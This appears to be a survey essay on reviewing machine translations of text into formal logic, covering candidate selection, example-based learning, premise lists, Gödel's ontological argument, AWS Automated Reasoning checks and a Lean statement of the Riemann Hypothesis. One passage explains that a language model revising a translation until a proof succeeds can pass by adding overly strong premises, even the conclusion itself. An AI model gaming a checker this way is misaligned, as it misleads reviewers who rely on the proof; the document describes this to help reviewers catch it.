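3. Every request carries valid credentials of some kind.

The search for a formula to enforce starts with the strictest and moves to the next strictest only if the extra cases it admits would still meet the requirement. If industry rules demand proof that a request is authorised for payments, a request with mutual TLS but no token does not provide that proof, so the search stops at formula 1. The search for a formula to rely on starts with the loosest and moves to the next loosest only if the requirement guarantees what that formula adds. The requirement guarantees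 credentials but not mutual TLS, so this search stops at formula 3.

The undecided cases are those that satisfy formula 3 but not formula 1. Acar and Goldweber call the formula that describes them the ambiguity residue. In this example, it shows what to ask the user, such as whether to accept a request that has a payment token but no mutual TLS.

If the candidates are poor, the formula to enforce may be much too strict, and in the worst case it rejects everything. But it won't let violations through unless someone wrongly approves one of the extra cases. In the experiments, a language model made these decisions. Experts assessed the results for 20 security requirements at Amazon Web Services and found all 20 safe to enforce, while picking the most common formula was unsafe in 5. When the same model judged each candidate as a whole instead of comparing neighbours, its choice was unsafe in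 5 cases and it rejected every candidate in another 6. On a further 152 requirements, Acar and Goldweber checked only the selections that a model judge had flagged and found 3 of them unsafe.

### Searching through every short formula

Another way to avoid depending on a model's candidates is to generate every formula up to a certain size. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, do this for temporal logic on finite runs:

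1. The user labels ten runs as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The program generates all formulas up to the size limit, keeps those that agree with the labels, and takes one of the smallest as its current guess.
3. It looks for a run on which the guess and a rival disagree. If there is none, the two are equivalent and it drops the rival.
4. Otherwise, the user labels the run and the program removes every formula that disagrees with the label. If the guess was wrong, the rival replaces it.
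5. The program stops when no remaining formula differs from the guess.

In one example, a robot must follow every pickup with a delivery, with no other pickup in between. At one point, the program's guess required only that a delivery come later. The program presented the run "pickup, pickup, delivery", and rejecting this run ruled out the guess. The example took 16 labels, including two at the start.

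Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 formulas, 20 with arbitrary runs and 16 in simulated environments such as a taxi on a grid. It always found a formula equivalent to the intended one on all possible runs. On average it needed 16.2 labels for arbitrary runs and 12.5 in the environments, including the initial sample of ten. For the largest formulas, the program generated up to 5.1 million candidates but needed only about 21 labels, because each label eliminates every formula inconsistent with it.

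These formulas were short, with at most seven operators and symbols. The first section's specification for two processes that share a resource has about 16, although a user could work through its three clauses separately. The program also needed the size of the intended formula, accurate to within one. Raising the size limit by one more for the largest formulas increased the running time from about 9 seconds to 70.

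The user can also give hints in words, such as "something required is missing". Correct hints reduced the number of labels by up to 16%. But when the program used an incorrect hint to narrow its search, it found the intended formula in only 74 of 100 attempts with arbitrary runs, compared with all 100 without the hint.

### Can people answer the questions?

Roy and Huang used a program that knew the intended formula to supply all the labels and hints, and they leave a study with people for future work. The assertion study also simulated its user, while *NeuroSTAR* and Acar and Goldweber relied on language models. These evaluations therefore measure how well the methods work when the answers are good, not how well people answer. Roy and Huang also describe a 2020 system by Gavran and colleagues that asks users to assess distinguishing behaviours of a robot.

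People may do better with examples than with formulas. Siu and colleagues' participants had to work out on their own whether a formula allowed a losing plan in capture the flag, and they often missed it. A solver could find a losing plan by comparing such a formula with a correct one. For example, it might produce a plan in which blue never brings the flag home. A player would then only have to decide whether that plan wins, which requires knowing the game but not logic.

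But one wrong label eliminates the correct formula, and the program may not detect the error unless a later answer rules out every remaining formula. If a person labels each run correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of getting every label right is about 90% for two labels but only about 44% for 16. Repeating some questions would help catch slips, but not a consistent misunderstanding of how the tool displays a run.

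### Writing the specification in two languages

A tool can also compare rival versions without asking anyone. The simplest method is to generate many formulas and choose the most common one, but models often repeat the same mistake. In the earlier task about the largest position at which a number drops, this method would choose a wrong formula because it was more common than the correct one.

Dai and colleagues try to make repeated mistakes less likely by having the model write the specification in two artificial languages. They call the languages contrapuntal, after the musical technique of combining independent melodies. The method has four steps:

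1. The model writes ten formulas in ordinary first-order logic.
2. A program cuts these formulas into fragments, which become the building blocks of two new languages. Both languages can express all ten formulas, but with different structures.
3. The model translates the English text ten times into each language.
4. The tool accepts a formula only if a solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

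For example, one language might build "if p, then q" from two blocks, "if p, then ▢" and "q", while the other might use three, "if ▢, then ▢", "p" and "q". The model then can't repeat the same structure in both.

Dai and colleagues prove that in every pair of languages their program produces, both languages can express all ten starting formulas, and no formula has the same structure in both. This theorem doesn't guarantee that an accepted formula is correct, because the model can still misunderstand the text in the same way twice, especially if all ten starting formulas contain the misunderstanding.

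They therefore measured how often two wrong formulas were equivalent. This happened less often for pairs across the two languages than for pairs within ordinary logic. The rates were 21.9% and 25.2% on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, and 5.7% and 10.1% on LiveCodeBench, a set of harder contest problems.

The next table gives the percentage of accepted formulas that allowed every correct output in the test set and caught every faulty program.

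| Tasks and model | Round trip | Voting | Two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-5.4 mini | 23.8 | 35.6 | 43.5 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash | 53.6 | 58.8 | 68.5 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 70.6 | 62.7 | 68.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8 | 26.4 | 50.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash | 32.6 | 43.7 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 41.1 | 57.9 | 63.9 |

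The new method did best in five of the six settings, but from a third to over half of the formulas it accepted still failed. It accepted a formula for only 29.8% of HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8% of LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 73.3% and 48.8% for voting. Each method's score covers only the tasks for which it accepted a formula, so part of the new method's advantage may come from rejecting harder tasks.

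By a rough calculation from the averages, voting produced a formula that passed for about 24% of HumanEval+ tasks and one that failed for about 49%. For the two-language method, both figures were about 15%. Someone who needs to trust the accepted formulas would prefer the two-language method, while someone who plans to check every formula might prefer voting.

Disagreement between the two artificial languages can also give a reviewer a useful question. One HumanEval+ task asks whether any rotation of one word occurs inside another, but doesn't specify the answer when the word to be rotated is empty. In ordinary logic, 13 of 22 valid formulas returned "true" in that case and only 2 clearly followed the rival reading, so a vote would have hidden the ambiguity. In one artificial language, 8 of 10 formulas returned "false", and in the other all 10 returned "true". The user can decide which answer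 is right for an empty word without reading either formula.

### Formal text that the user can read

Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, take a different approach and keep the formal language simple enough for its users. It is for people who build web applications by describing them to an AI agent and who may not be able to read the code. The language refers only to elements on the screen, user actions, stored data and calls to other services. A typical constraint is

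`P(w(cartCount) | A(addCharger)) = 1`

or, in words: whenever the user clicks the button to add a charger, the application writes a value to the cart counter. The 1 means "always", and a 0 would mean "never". Users create constraints by clicking on the relevant parts of their own application, and FlowCheck then analyses the possible paths through the code.

In one example, a shop displays "Discount applied!" after the user enters a promotional code but never updates the total. A user who only looks at the message might think the feature works. With FlowCheck, the user can require that the code affect the displayed total and that the new total remain after the page reloads. The analysis shows that neither happens.

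FlowCheck found all 30 faults that Vir and colleagues planted in four applications and raised no false alarms. The best of three language models found 26. However, each planted fault violated an existing constraint, so this result shows that the analysis works but not that people can state the constraints they need.

The language's simplicity also limits what it can catch. When Vir and colleagues had three AI systems build and modify four applications each, they observed 23 different failures, only 11 of which the language could fully express. Detecting some of the others, such as a swipe that has no effect, may require running the application. A loose constraint can also miss a fault that the language can express. If a user requires only that a click change the total, an application that writes the wrong total will pass.

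nl2spec, the 2023 system by Cosler and colleagues, keeps ordinary temporal logic but breaks the translation into phrases. The model shows which part of the sentence corresponds to which part of the formula. The user can edit, delete or add entries in this list, and the model then translates the sentence again. For the robot command "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", the list might include:

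| Phrase | Translation |
|---|---|
| reach C | `F[0,10] C` |
| avoiding A | `G[0,10] ¬A` |
| reach C while avoiding A | `F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A` |

The translations of "reach C" and "avoiding A" are the same whether the robot must avoid A on both routes or only on the way to C. Only the translation of the longest phrase shows which reading the model used. A list of short phrases can therefore look correct even when the model has combined them wrongly.

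The user must also still read small pieces of logic, and people often misread formulas as short as `Red U Green`. SynthTL, published in 2024 by Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel, who had all worked on nl2spec, also lets users examine a translation in parts. Mendoza and Trippel then helped develop ARTEMIS, which uses whole runs as examples.

### Errors that examples find poorly

Random examples often miss rare cases. Roy and Huang also tried a faster version of their method, which compared the current guess with only three rivals per round and often stopped with a wrong formula. With arbitrary runs, 60 random tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In the simulated environments, 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135, and 300 tests exposed 21. The formulas the tests missed were wrong on at most an estimated 0.2% of random runs. A solver can construct such a run directly, but only if there is a rival formula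 that gives a different answer on it.

Examples can't show some differences between formulas, because the environment that supplies the examples can't produce a run that would reveal them. In the taxi world, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver the passenger" accept the same possible runs, because a delivery always requires a pickup. Leaving out impossible runs saves the user time, but the two formulas may no longer be interchangeable if the environment changes.

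Examples of acceptable behaviour are not enough by themselves because the formula "true" accepts all of them, as Neider and Roy (2025) point out in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*. Adding examples of unacceptable behaviour rules out "true", but a long formula can still fit any finite set of examples by listing how they differ, without capturing the general rule. Methods that learn from examples therefore usually prefer short formulas. A short formula is a reasonable guess about what the user meant, but it can be wrong.

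Requirements about unlimited time are especially difficult to check with examples. No finite part of a run can violate "every request eventually receives a grant", because the grant may still come. Non-empty finite runs also can't distinguish `G F on`, which requires a light to be on again and again forever, from `F G on`, which requires it to stay on from some moment onwards. A light that blinks forever satisfies only the first formula, but on a non-empty finite run both are true exactly when the light is on in the last step. In one of Roy and Huang's tests with an incorrect hint, the program returned `F G` where the intended formula was `G F`, and the two differed only on the empty run. To separate them, a tool has to show an infinite run, for example as a sequence marked "repeat forever", and the user has to understand that marking.

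Finally, an example can show only what the vocabulary can describe. If the vocabulary has only r for a request and g for a grant, a run can't show which process made the request and which received the grant. A user who sees a request followed by a grant may approve the run, assuming that both belong to the same process. More runs in the same vocabulary would not reveal the misunderstanding. The user would have to notice that the processes aren't identified, and a tool that presents only runs gives no particular reason to check.

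## What do stated assumptions make reviewable, and what stays hidden?

A proof that a checker accepts shows that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. When a translator lists the premises separately, a reviewer can accept or reject each one without following the proof. But a conclusion can also depend on things that never appear as premises, such as the definition of a symbol or a default value in a software library.

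With premises P₁ to Pₙ and a conclusion C, the checker establishes that this formula is true in every case:

`P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ ... ∧ Pₙ → C`

Adding a premise never breaks a proof that the premises imply a conclusion, because it only reduces the number of cases in which the conclusion has to hold. A model that keeps revising its translation until the proof succeeds can therefore succeed by adding premises, in the extreme case the conclusion itself. A missing premise attracts attention because the proof fails, but a premise that is too strong doesn't make the proof fail.

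### Where assumptions come from

An invented passage from a company's safety manual reads: "Everyone in the laboratory must wear a badge. The security office issues badges only to people who have completed the safety training. Every visitor must have an escort. So everyone in the laboratory has completed the safety training."

A translator might write four premises, each of which applies to every person:

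| | Premise | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone in the laboratory wears a badge | `In → Badge` | Manual |
| 2 | Everyone with a badge issued to them has completed the training | `Issued → Trained` | Manual |
| 3 | Every visitor has an escort | `Visitor → Escort` | Manual |
| 4 | Everyone who wears a badge wears one issued to them | `Badge → Issued` | Translator |

The conclusion is `In → Trained`. Premise 4 isn't in the manual, but it is the only premise that connects wearing a badge with receiving one. Most readers would assume it without noticing, but it is false if colleagues lend each other badges.

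Some assumptions are harder to see. The manual's first sentence is a rule, but premise 1 states a fact, so the translation assumes that people obey the rule. The symbol `Trained` has no date, so the model treats training as never expiring. "Everyone" might have meant only the staff, since visitors have their own rule.

| Origin of the assumption | Example | How a reviewer can judge it |
|---|---|---|
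| The text | Visitors have escorts | Compare it with the manual |
| Added to make the inference work | Nobody wears a borrowed badge | Ask whether the manual's author accepts it |
| The environment | People obey the badge rule | Watch the door |
| The definition of a symbol | Training never expires | Read the symbol's description, if there is one |
| A choice between readings | "Everyone" includes visitors | Ask the author what they meant |

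One premise can have more than one origin. Labeling premise 1 as, say, "from the manual" would be accurate, but it would draw attention away from whether people obey.

### Testing the four premises

Each formula concerns one person at a time, so a solver can treat every symbol as simply true or false for some arbitrary person.

To test consistency, the solver looks for an assignment that makes all four premises true. Making every symbol false is enough. That assignment describes somebody who is outside the laboratory and has no badge, so it doesn't show whether the premises allow anyone to be inside. A better test also requires `In` to be true. The solver then finds a person who is in the laboratory, wears a badge issued to them and has completed the training. Requiring both `In` and `Visitor` produces a trained visitor with an escort.

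To find out which premises the conclusion depends on, the solver adds the negation of the conclusion, `In ∧ ¬Trained`, and again looks for an assignment that makes everything true. None exists, because `In` requires `Badge` by premise 1, `Badge` requires `Issued` by premise 4, and `Issued` requires `Trained` by premise 2, which contradicts `¬Trained`. Many solvers can report the formulas that produced the contradiction, a set known as an unsatisfiable core. Here the core contains premises 1, 2 and 4, so a reviewer who cares only about this conclusion can skip premise 3.

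For the removal test, the solver deletes one premise at a time and looks for a person in the laboratory without training:

| Deleted premise | What the solver finds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone in the laboratory with no badge and no training |
| 2 | Someone untrained whose badge the office issued to them |
| 3 | Nobody; the conclusion still follows |
| 4 | Someone untrained who wears a badge that the office did not issue to them |

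The last row restates the translator's addition as a question that a laboratory manager can answer without reading logic: could an untrained person be inside with somebody else's badge?

The removal test is less reliable when the conclusion follows in more than one way. Suppose the translator had added a fifth premise, `In → Trained`, which is just the conclusion. Deleting any one premise would leave the conclusion provable, so each would look dispensable. The solver would have to search for every minimal set of premises that proves the conclusion. It would find two, one with premises 1, 2 and 4, and one with only the fifth premise. Finding the fifth premise alone in a set would expose the circular argument.

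These tests check how the premises relate to one another and to the conclusion. They don't show whether any premise is true, and they can't produce a case in which a person's training has expired, because the model can't represent expired training.

### When premises contradict each other

Suppose the manual also exempts visitors from the training, and the translator writes this as `Visitor → ¬Trained`. This is a mistake, because an exempt person may have done the training anyway. The five premises are still consistent, but together they imply that no visitor is ever in the laboratory. The conclusion that everyone inside is trained still follows, even though the manual's author expects untrained visitors to be there with their escorts.

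The rules contradict each other when applied to Kim, a visitor who is in the laboratory. Premises 1, 4 and 2 imply that Kim is trained, and the new premise implies that Kim is not. Anything follows from a contradiction, including that Kim can fly. Since Kim is trained, "Kim is trained or Kim can fly" is true. Kim is also not trained, which rules out the first half, so Kim can fly. Both steps are valid, and a proof assistant would be right to accept them. A solver reaches the same result in one step, because no assignment makes the premises true, so none makes them true and the conclusion false.

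The rules alone would have passed a consistency test. The contradiction appears only when the test includes a visitor in the laboratory, so a reviewer should test the premises on a few ordinary cases of each kind.

### Gödel's inconsistent axioms

In 1970, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote a formal argument that a God-like being, meaning one with every positive property, necessarily exists. The argument became popular among philosophers, but its axioms contradict each other. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that no one noticed the contradiction until the automated proof-search program Leo-II detected it in 2013.

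The contradiction needs only three of Gödel's axioms:

- A property and its negation are never both positive.
- Necessary existence is a positive property.
- Any property that necessarily follows from a positive property is positive.

It also depends on two definitions. An essence of a being is a property from which all of that being's properties necessarily follow. A being exists necessarily if, for each of its essences, there must be something with that essence.

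1. Take a property that nothing can have, such as being different from oneself. Every property follows from it vacuously, so by the definition it is an essence of every being.
2. For a being to exist necessarily, there would have to be something that is different from itself. So nothing can exist necessarily.
3. Necessary existence is positive by axiom. Since nothing can have it, every property follows from it, so every property is positive.
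4. A property and its negation are then both positive, which the first axiom rules out.

(Step 2 assumes that for every possible world there is at least one world that is possible relative to it. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, deals with the remaining case separately, and it leads to a contradiction too.)

A reader who checked the three axioms one by one could accept each of them, because the fault is in the definition of essence. When the logician Dana Scott transcribed the argument, he changed this definition so that a being must actually have its essence, which blocks step 1. According to *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019), Leo-II found the contradiction only in Gödel's unedited version. Finding it took less time than explaining it, and Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo describe understanding and verifying the program's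 refutation as time-consuming.

A set of premises can be consistent and yet unacceptable. Scott's version still implies modal collapse, meaning that everything true is necessarily true. Anyone who thinks that some things could have been otherwise has to reject one of Scott's axioms or definitions. Reviewers can therefore benefit from deriving a few further consequences from a set of premises, including some that the author never mentioned.

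Benzmüller translated this whole family of arguments from Isabelle to Lean and recorded which axioms each theorem's proof used. In Scott's version, the proof that there is at most one God-like being uses one of the five axioms. The proof that such a being necessarily exists uses all five, plus the assumption that possibility is symmetric, meaning that if world v is possible from world w, then w is possible from v. A reader who rejects the axiom about necessary existence can still accept the uniqueness result.

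These records show what one proof used, which may be more than the theorem needs. Benzmüller's first Lean proof of the inconsistency in Gödel's argument assumed that at least one individual exists, but only because an automatic simplification step happened to use that assumption. He rewrote the proof without it. In another variant, the proof that a God-like being is possible uses symmetry, but a companion article gives a proof that doesn't. Showing that an assumption is necessary requires a countermodel, a situation in which the other premises are true and the conclusion is false. For the conclusion of necessary existence in Scott's version, a model finder had already produced a countermodel in which possibility is reflexive and transitive, so those two conditions can't replace symmetry.

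Moving the argument to Lean also revealed an assumption that Isabelle does not list. The inconsistency proof needs at least one possible world. If there were none, every axiom about all worlds would be vacuously true and Gödel's axioms would be consistent. Isabelle requires every type to have at least one member, so nobody has to state this assumption. Lean allows empty types, so Benzmüller had to add it as an axiom. Nobody is likely to dispute that a possible world exists, but this shows that a tool's list of dependencies omits assumptions built into the tool's own logic.

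A premise can also stand in for a missing proof. For one repaired version of Gödel's argument, automatic provers had reported a proof that a God-like being is possible, but Isabelle's trusted methods could not reconstruct it. The formal files for Benzmüller and Scott's *Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* therefore include the statement as an axiom, and several later results depend on it. Benzmüller has since proved the statement in both systems. Before that, a reader could have learned of the gap from the list of axioms but not from the theorems.

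### A number that may not exist

A list of premises would not include the assumption in the Lean example by Bastounis and colleagues, where `sInf` silently returns 0 when the "least natural number" n does not exist. The theorem is an equation about 1/(n + 1) with no premises, so a reviewer has nothing to test for consistency, use or removal. The English phrase "the least natural number" presupposes that there is one, but the Lean version replaces that presupposition with the library's default value. Such defaults are common in Mathlib, where 1/0, for example, equals 0.

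A translator can turn the presupposition into a premise. Let `Least(n)` mean that n is not a sum of two natural numbers and that every smaller natural number is. The translation then becomes:

`∀n (Least(n) → (1/(n+1) + 1)² = (1/(n+1))² + 2/(n+1) + 1)`

Now a reviewer can see the assumption and ask whether any number satisfies it. None does, so the formula is vacuously true.

The use test would be misleading here. The equation holds for every natural number n, so its proof doesn't need `Least(n)`, and a tool would report the premise as unused. Deleting it would leave a stronger theorem that is still true, but would remove the only sign that the text refers to a particular number. The text may need a premise to make sense even if the proof doesn't use it. Mathlib has another function, `Nat.find`, that avoids the problem. It also returns the least number with a given property, but it requires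 a proof that such a number exists, so nobody can write the formula without supplying or assuming one.

### What the undecidability theorem covers

Bastounis and colleagues use a more general form of this example to prove that no program can always recognise such a failed presupposition. Choose a whole number k of at least 9, and let a program list all the polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on that have integer coefficients and k + 1 variables. For each e, define nₑ as the least natural number n for which this equation has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ:

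`pₑ(n, x₁, ..., xₖ) = 0`

The theorem is that the set of all e for which nₑ exists is Σ⁰₂-complete. A Σ⁰₂ question has the form "is there an n such that, for every x, a certain condition holds?", where a program can check the condition for any given n and x. "Complete" means the question about nₑ is at least as hard as every other question of this form. No program can answer it correctly for all e, even one that can look up whether any given program halts.

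The proof turns programs into polynomials. A result by Davis, Putnam, Robinson and Matiyasevich implies that for any program there is a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. Nine unknowns are enough, which is why k must be at least 9. For the polynomial that corresponds to a given program, nₑ exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Deciding this for every program is harder than the halting problem. A second theorem covers definitions of n that alternate "for every" and "there is" more often, and shows that the question gets harder with each alternation.

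From this, Bastounis and colleagues conclude that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem". The claim applies to a translator that must always either give a faithful translation or correctly state that none exists. It does not cover a translator that may also answer "I don't know". Such a translator could translate a text like this only after finding a proof that the number exists. They accept that a translator will have to leave many cases undecided.

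The conclusion also depends on what counts as a faithful translation. A simple program could turn every text of this type into a conditional that begins "if n is the least number such that", without knowing whether n exists. It could also write "there is a least number n such that", followed by the rest of the text. If no such number exists, this second formula is false, so there is no valid proof for Lean to accept. Either rule moves the undecidable question from the translation to the mathematics. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide every mathematical question.

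Bastounis and colleagues' definition rules out both workarounds. They hold that if n does not exist, the text has no faithful translation and a translator should refuse to translate it. On this view, the conditional is a mistranslation exactly when nothing satisfies its premise, and the translator would need to know when that is the case.

The objection has some merit against the conditional, which is weaker than the text because the text's author treats n as a number that exists, while the conditional leaves that open. It is less convincing against the "there is" version. If a text makes a false claim, a false formula seems a good translation of it. Philosophers have long disputed this. Bertrand Russell thought that a sentence about "the present King of France" asserts that there is one and is therefore false, while Peter Strawson thought it only presupposes a king and is neither true nor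 false. The theorem limits translators on Strawson's view, whereas on Russell's the translation is easy and only the proof may be impossible to find.

Either way, the theorem is no reason to prefer a human reviewer, since nobody has shown that people can answer every question of this kind. It is, however, a good reason to have the translator write out presuppositions, so that a person or a prover can work on the particular case.

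### Rules extracted from a company handbook

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product in which people without training in logic review formal assumptions. A company uploads a document, such as an employee handbook, and language models extract rules in formal logic and the variables those rules use. When a chatbot later answers an employee's question, several models express the question and answer in the same variables, and a solver checks the result against the rules.

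A typical rule in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* concerns parental leave:

`isFullTime ∧ tenureMonths > 12 → eligibleForParentalLeave`

The facts in the employee's question usually become premises, and the chatbot's answer becomes a claim. The solver's main verdicts correspond to the tests above. The examples in the last column assume this is the only rule.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
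|---|---|---|
| VALID | The rules and premises imply the claim | Full-time, 18 months: "You are eligible" |
| INVALID | The rules and premises imply that the claim is false | Full-time, 18 months: "You are not eligible" |
| SATISFIABLE | They imply neither | Full-time, 6 months: "You are not eligible" |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The rules and premises contradict each other | "I'm full-time and also part-time" |

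Because IMPOSSIBLE is a separate verdict, contradictory premises don't make every claim VALID.

The third example can be read in two ways. Most people would take "full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible" to mean that others are not. The formal rule gives only a sufficient condition, so it doesn't exclude anyone from leave. A reviewer who checks whether the rule is true would approve it, and would have to ask separately whether the handbook's author meant more than that.

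A more serious error is a rule with no condition. The rule `eligibleForParentalLeave` makes everyone eligible. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices*, this is the most common and most damaging mistake in these rule sets. An input that describes an ineligible employee produces the verdict IMPOSSIBLE. By the same logic, if a chatbot told a new employee "you are eligible", its answer would receive the verdict VALID unless another rule interfered. Unconditional rules are appropriate for limits such as "an account balance is never negative".

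Conflicts can also be confined to one group, as with the visitors in the laboratory. In an example from AWS, one rule makes full-time employees eligible for leave and another makes first-year employees ineligible. These rules conflict only for full-time employees in their first year.

The system produces a fidelity report for reviewers. The report splits the document into short numbered statements and links every rule and variable to the statements that support it, with an explanation and an accuracy score. A second score measures how much of the document the rules cover. AWS intends the report for subject experts who don't understand formal logic, but gives no figures on how many errors they catch with it. The links should at least make it easier to spot a rule with no basis in the text.

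That advantage can disappear if a user follows AWS's advice to have a language model rewrite long documents as if-then rules before uploading them. AWS warns that the model may invent rules or drop exceptions. If the user uploads the rewritten version, the report presumably links each extracted rule to that version, so an invented rule would appear to have a valid source. AWS therefore tells users to compare the rewritten text with the original themselves.

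Many of the assumptions are in the descriptions of the variables. If the description of `tenureMonths` is only "How long the employee has worked", the system may translate "2 years" as 2 instead of 24, as AWS notes in its advice on failed tests. The solver then can't confirm that the employee is eligible, even though the rule is right and the solver makes no mistake. The recommended description specifies complete months of continuous employment and explains how to convert years. This fixes the units, but the requirement that employment be continuous is a new condition, which may shorten the tenure of someone who left the company and came back. A reviewer has to find out whether the company counts tenure that way.

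A variable's type can also contain an assumption. If `customerType` can be either "veteran" or "teacher", the assumption is that nobody is both. No rule states this, so a reviewer who reads only the rules will miss it.

The system also reports parts of a message that it recognised as relevant but could not translate. AWS's example is "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the verdict may be VALID, but "fake doctor's note" will probably appear in the list of untranslated premises. Such a list is useful in any translation because it shows the reviewer what the formula leaves out, but it can only include things the text mentions. The manual in the laboratory example contains nothing about training expiring, so no such list would include it.

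Since June 2026, the system can also change its own assumptions. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced one process that works out what changes a set of rules needs to pass the user's tests, and another that rewrites variable descriptions and types so that fewer translations are ambiguous. Both save work, but a rule set can pass every test and still misrepresent the handbook in cases that no test covers. An expert who approved the earlier rules and descriptions should at least see what changed, because that approval doesn't cover the new ones.

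### Incomplete, long and ambiguous lists

A list of assumptions can't cover everything about the world. As Neha Rungta of Amazon said of her company's own product in AIwire's *Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems* (2024), "You don't have the rules of the entire world." The list can be more complete for a formal argument, because if the proof needs a premise that nobody has stated or built into the definitions, the proof fails and a solver can often produce a counterexample. That is how premise 4 got into the laboratory model. A list still tends to omit how the symbols connect to the world, such as whether `Trained` means "trained this year".

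An incomplete list of assumptions could also make reviewers too confident. Incomplete comments seem to have had this effect in Kaufman and colleagues' Python experiment, but a comment on one line of code differs from a list of assumptions, so the experiment is only weak evidence about such lists.

A long list of premises is hard to review, but it helps to list the premises for each conclusion separately. Benzmüller's records do this, and show that some theorems depend on one axiom and others on six. AWS recommends building a rule set one section at a time, and considers 10 well-tested rules more useful than 100 untested ones. A reviewer who can't read everything could start with the premises that the translator added. These have no counterpart in the original text, so comparing the rest of the translation with it won't test them.

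A listed assumption can itself be ambiguous, because people usually state assumptions in ordinary language. For example, one axiom in Gödel's ontological argument makes the combination of two positive properties positive, and a footnote extends it to "any number of summands". The formal version covers every set of positive properties, including sets with one member and the empty set. Combining the properties in the empty set gives a property that every being trivially has, so the axiom makes that property positive.

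The axiom makes being God-like positive, since being God-like combines all the positive properties. Applied to a set containing just one positive property, the axiom also makes positive any property that necessarily belongs to the same beings. If a God-like being were impossible, no being could be God-like, just as no being can have an impossible property, so the impossible property would be positive too. But its negation, which is true of everything, is also positive, and Gödel's axioms don't allow a property and its negation to both be positive. So a God-like being is possible.

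The derivation works only if the axiom also covers the empty set, which Benzmüller considers arguably more than the footnote intends. In a list of assumptions, "any number" would look the same on both readings, so a reviewer would have to ask whether the number can be zero.

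## When is it enough to read only the theorem?

A reader can trust a theorem without reading its proof if reliable checkers have accepted the proof and the theorem is short and uses only definitions that many people have already examined. The Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, now meets both conditions. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had written with the company's language model, Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library but no conventional paper. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

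Alpöge acknowledged that he is not yet an expert in the parts of the proof Claude worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Business Standard reports that he later described the Lean code as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". A referee would reject an ordinary paper submitted with these admissions, but here they hardly affect whether the theorem is true.

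The kernel checks only whether the proof term proves the statement. The proof may introduce thousands of definitions, some useless or misleadingly named. If a lemma called `primeNumberTheorem` only proves that 1 = 1, any later step that needs the real prime number theorem will fail. A definition inside the proof can affect the final theorem's meaning only if the theorem's statement uses it. A reader therefore has to examine only the statement, the definitions it depends on and the axioms that the proof uses.

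### One line of Mathlib

The hypothesis concerns the Riemann zeta function, ζ. For a complex number s with real part greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum of 1/1ˢ, 1/2ˢ, 1/3ˢ and so on. There is exactly one way to extend this function to every complex number except 1 so that it remains differentiable. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

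Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that brought the theory of this function into Mathlib, along with a formal statement of the hypothesis:

`∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2`

The formal statement means that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) is zero, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

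| Condition | Reason for it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | The claim concerns only zeros | The statement is false, for example at s = 3 |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | Excludes the trivial zeros | The statement is false at s = −2 |
| `s ≠ 1` | ζ has no value at 1 | The statement depends on the value that Mathlib assigns there |

Natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so n + 1 makes the list of trivial zeros start at −2. The type of n matters much more. If n could be any complex number, every s would equal −2(n + 1) for some n, so the second condition would exclude every s and the hypothesis would be vacuously true. The type of 1/2 also matters, because Lean rounds down when dividing natural numbers, which would make 1/2 equal 0. Here Lean treats 1/2 as a real number because `s.re` is one.

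The third condition is there because a Lean function must return a value for every input. Mathlib's construction happens to give ζ(1) the value (γ − ln 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant. This value isn't zero, so the first condition already excludes s = 1 and the third is logically redundant. But it saves the reader from needing to know the value. If the construction had returned 0, as Mathlib's division by zero does, the statement would be false without the third condition.

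The only name left to check is `riemannZeta`. Mathlib defines it through an integral transform that looks nothing like the sum above, so few readers would recognise it. They don't need to, because Mathlib also contains proofs that the function equals the sum whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. These two properties determine the function everywhere except at 1.

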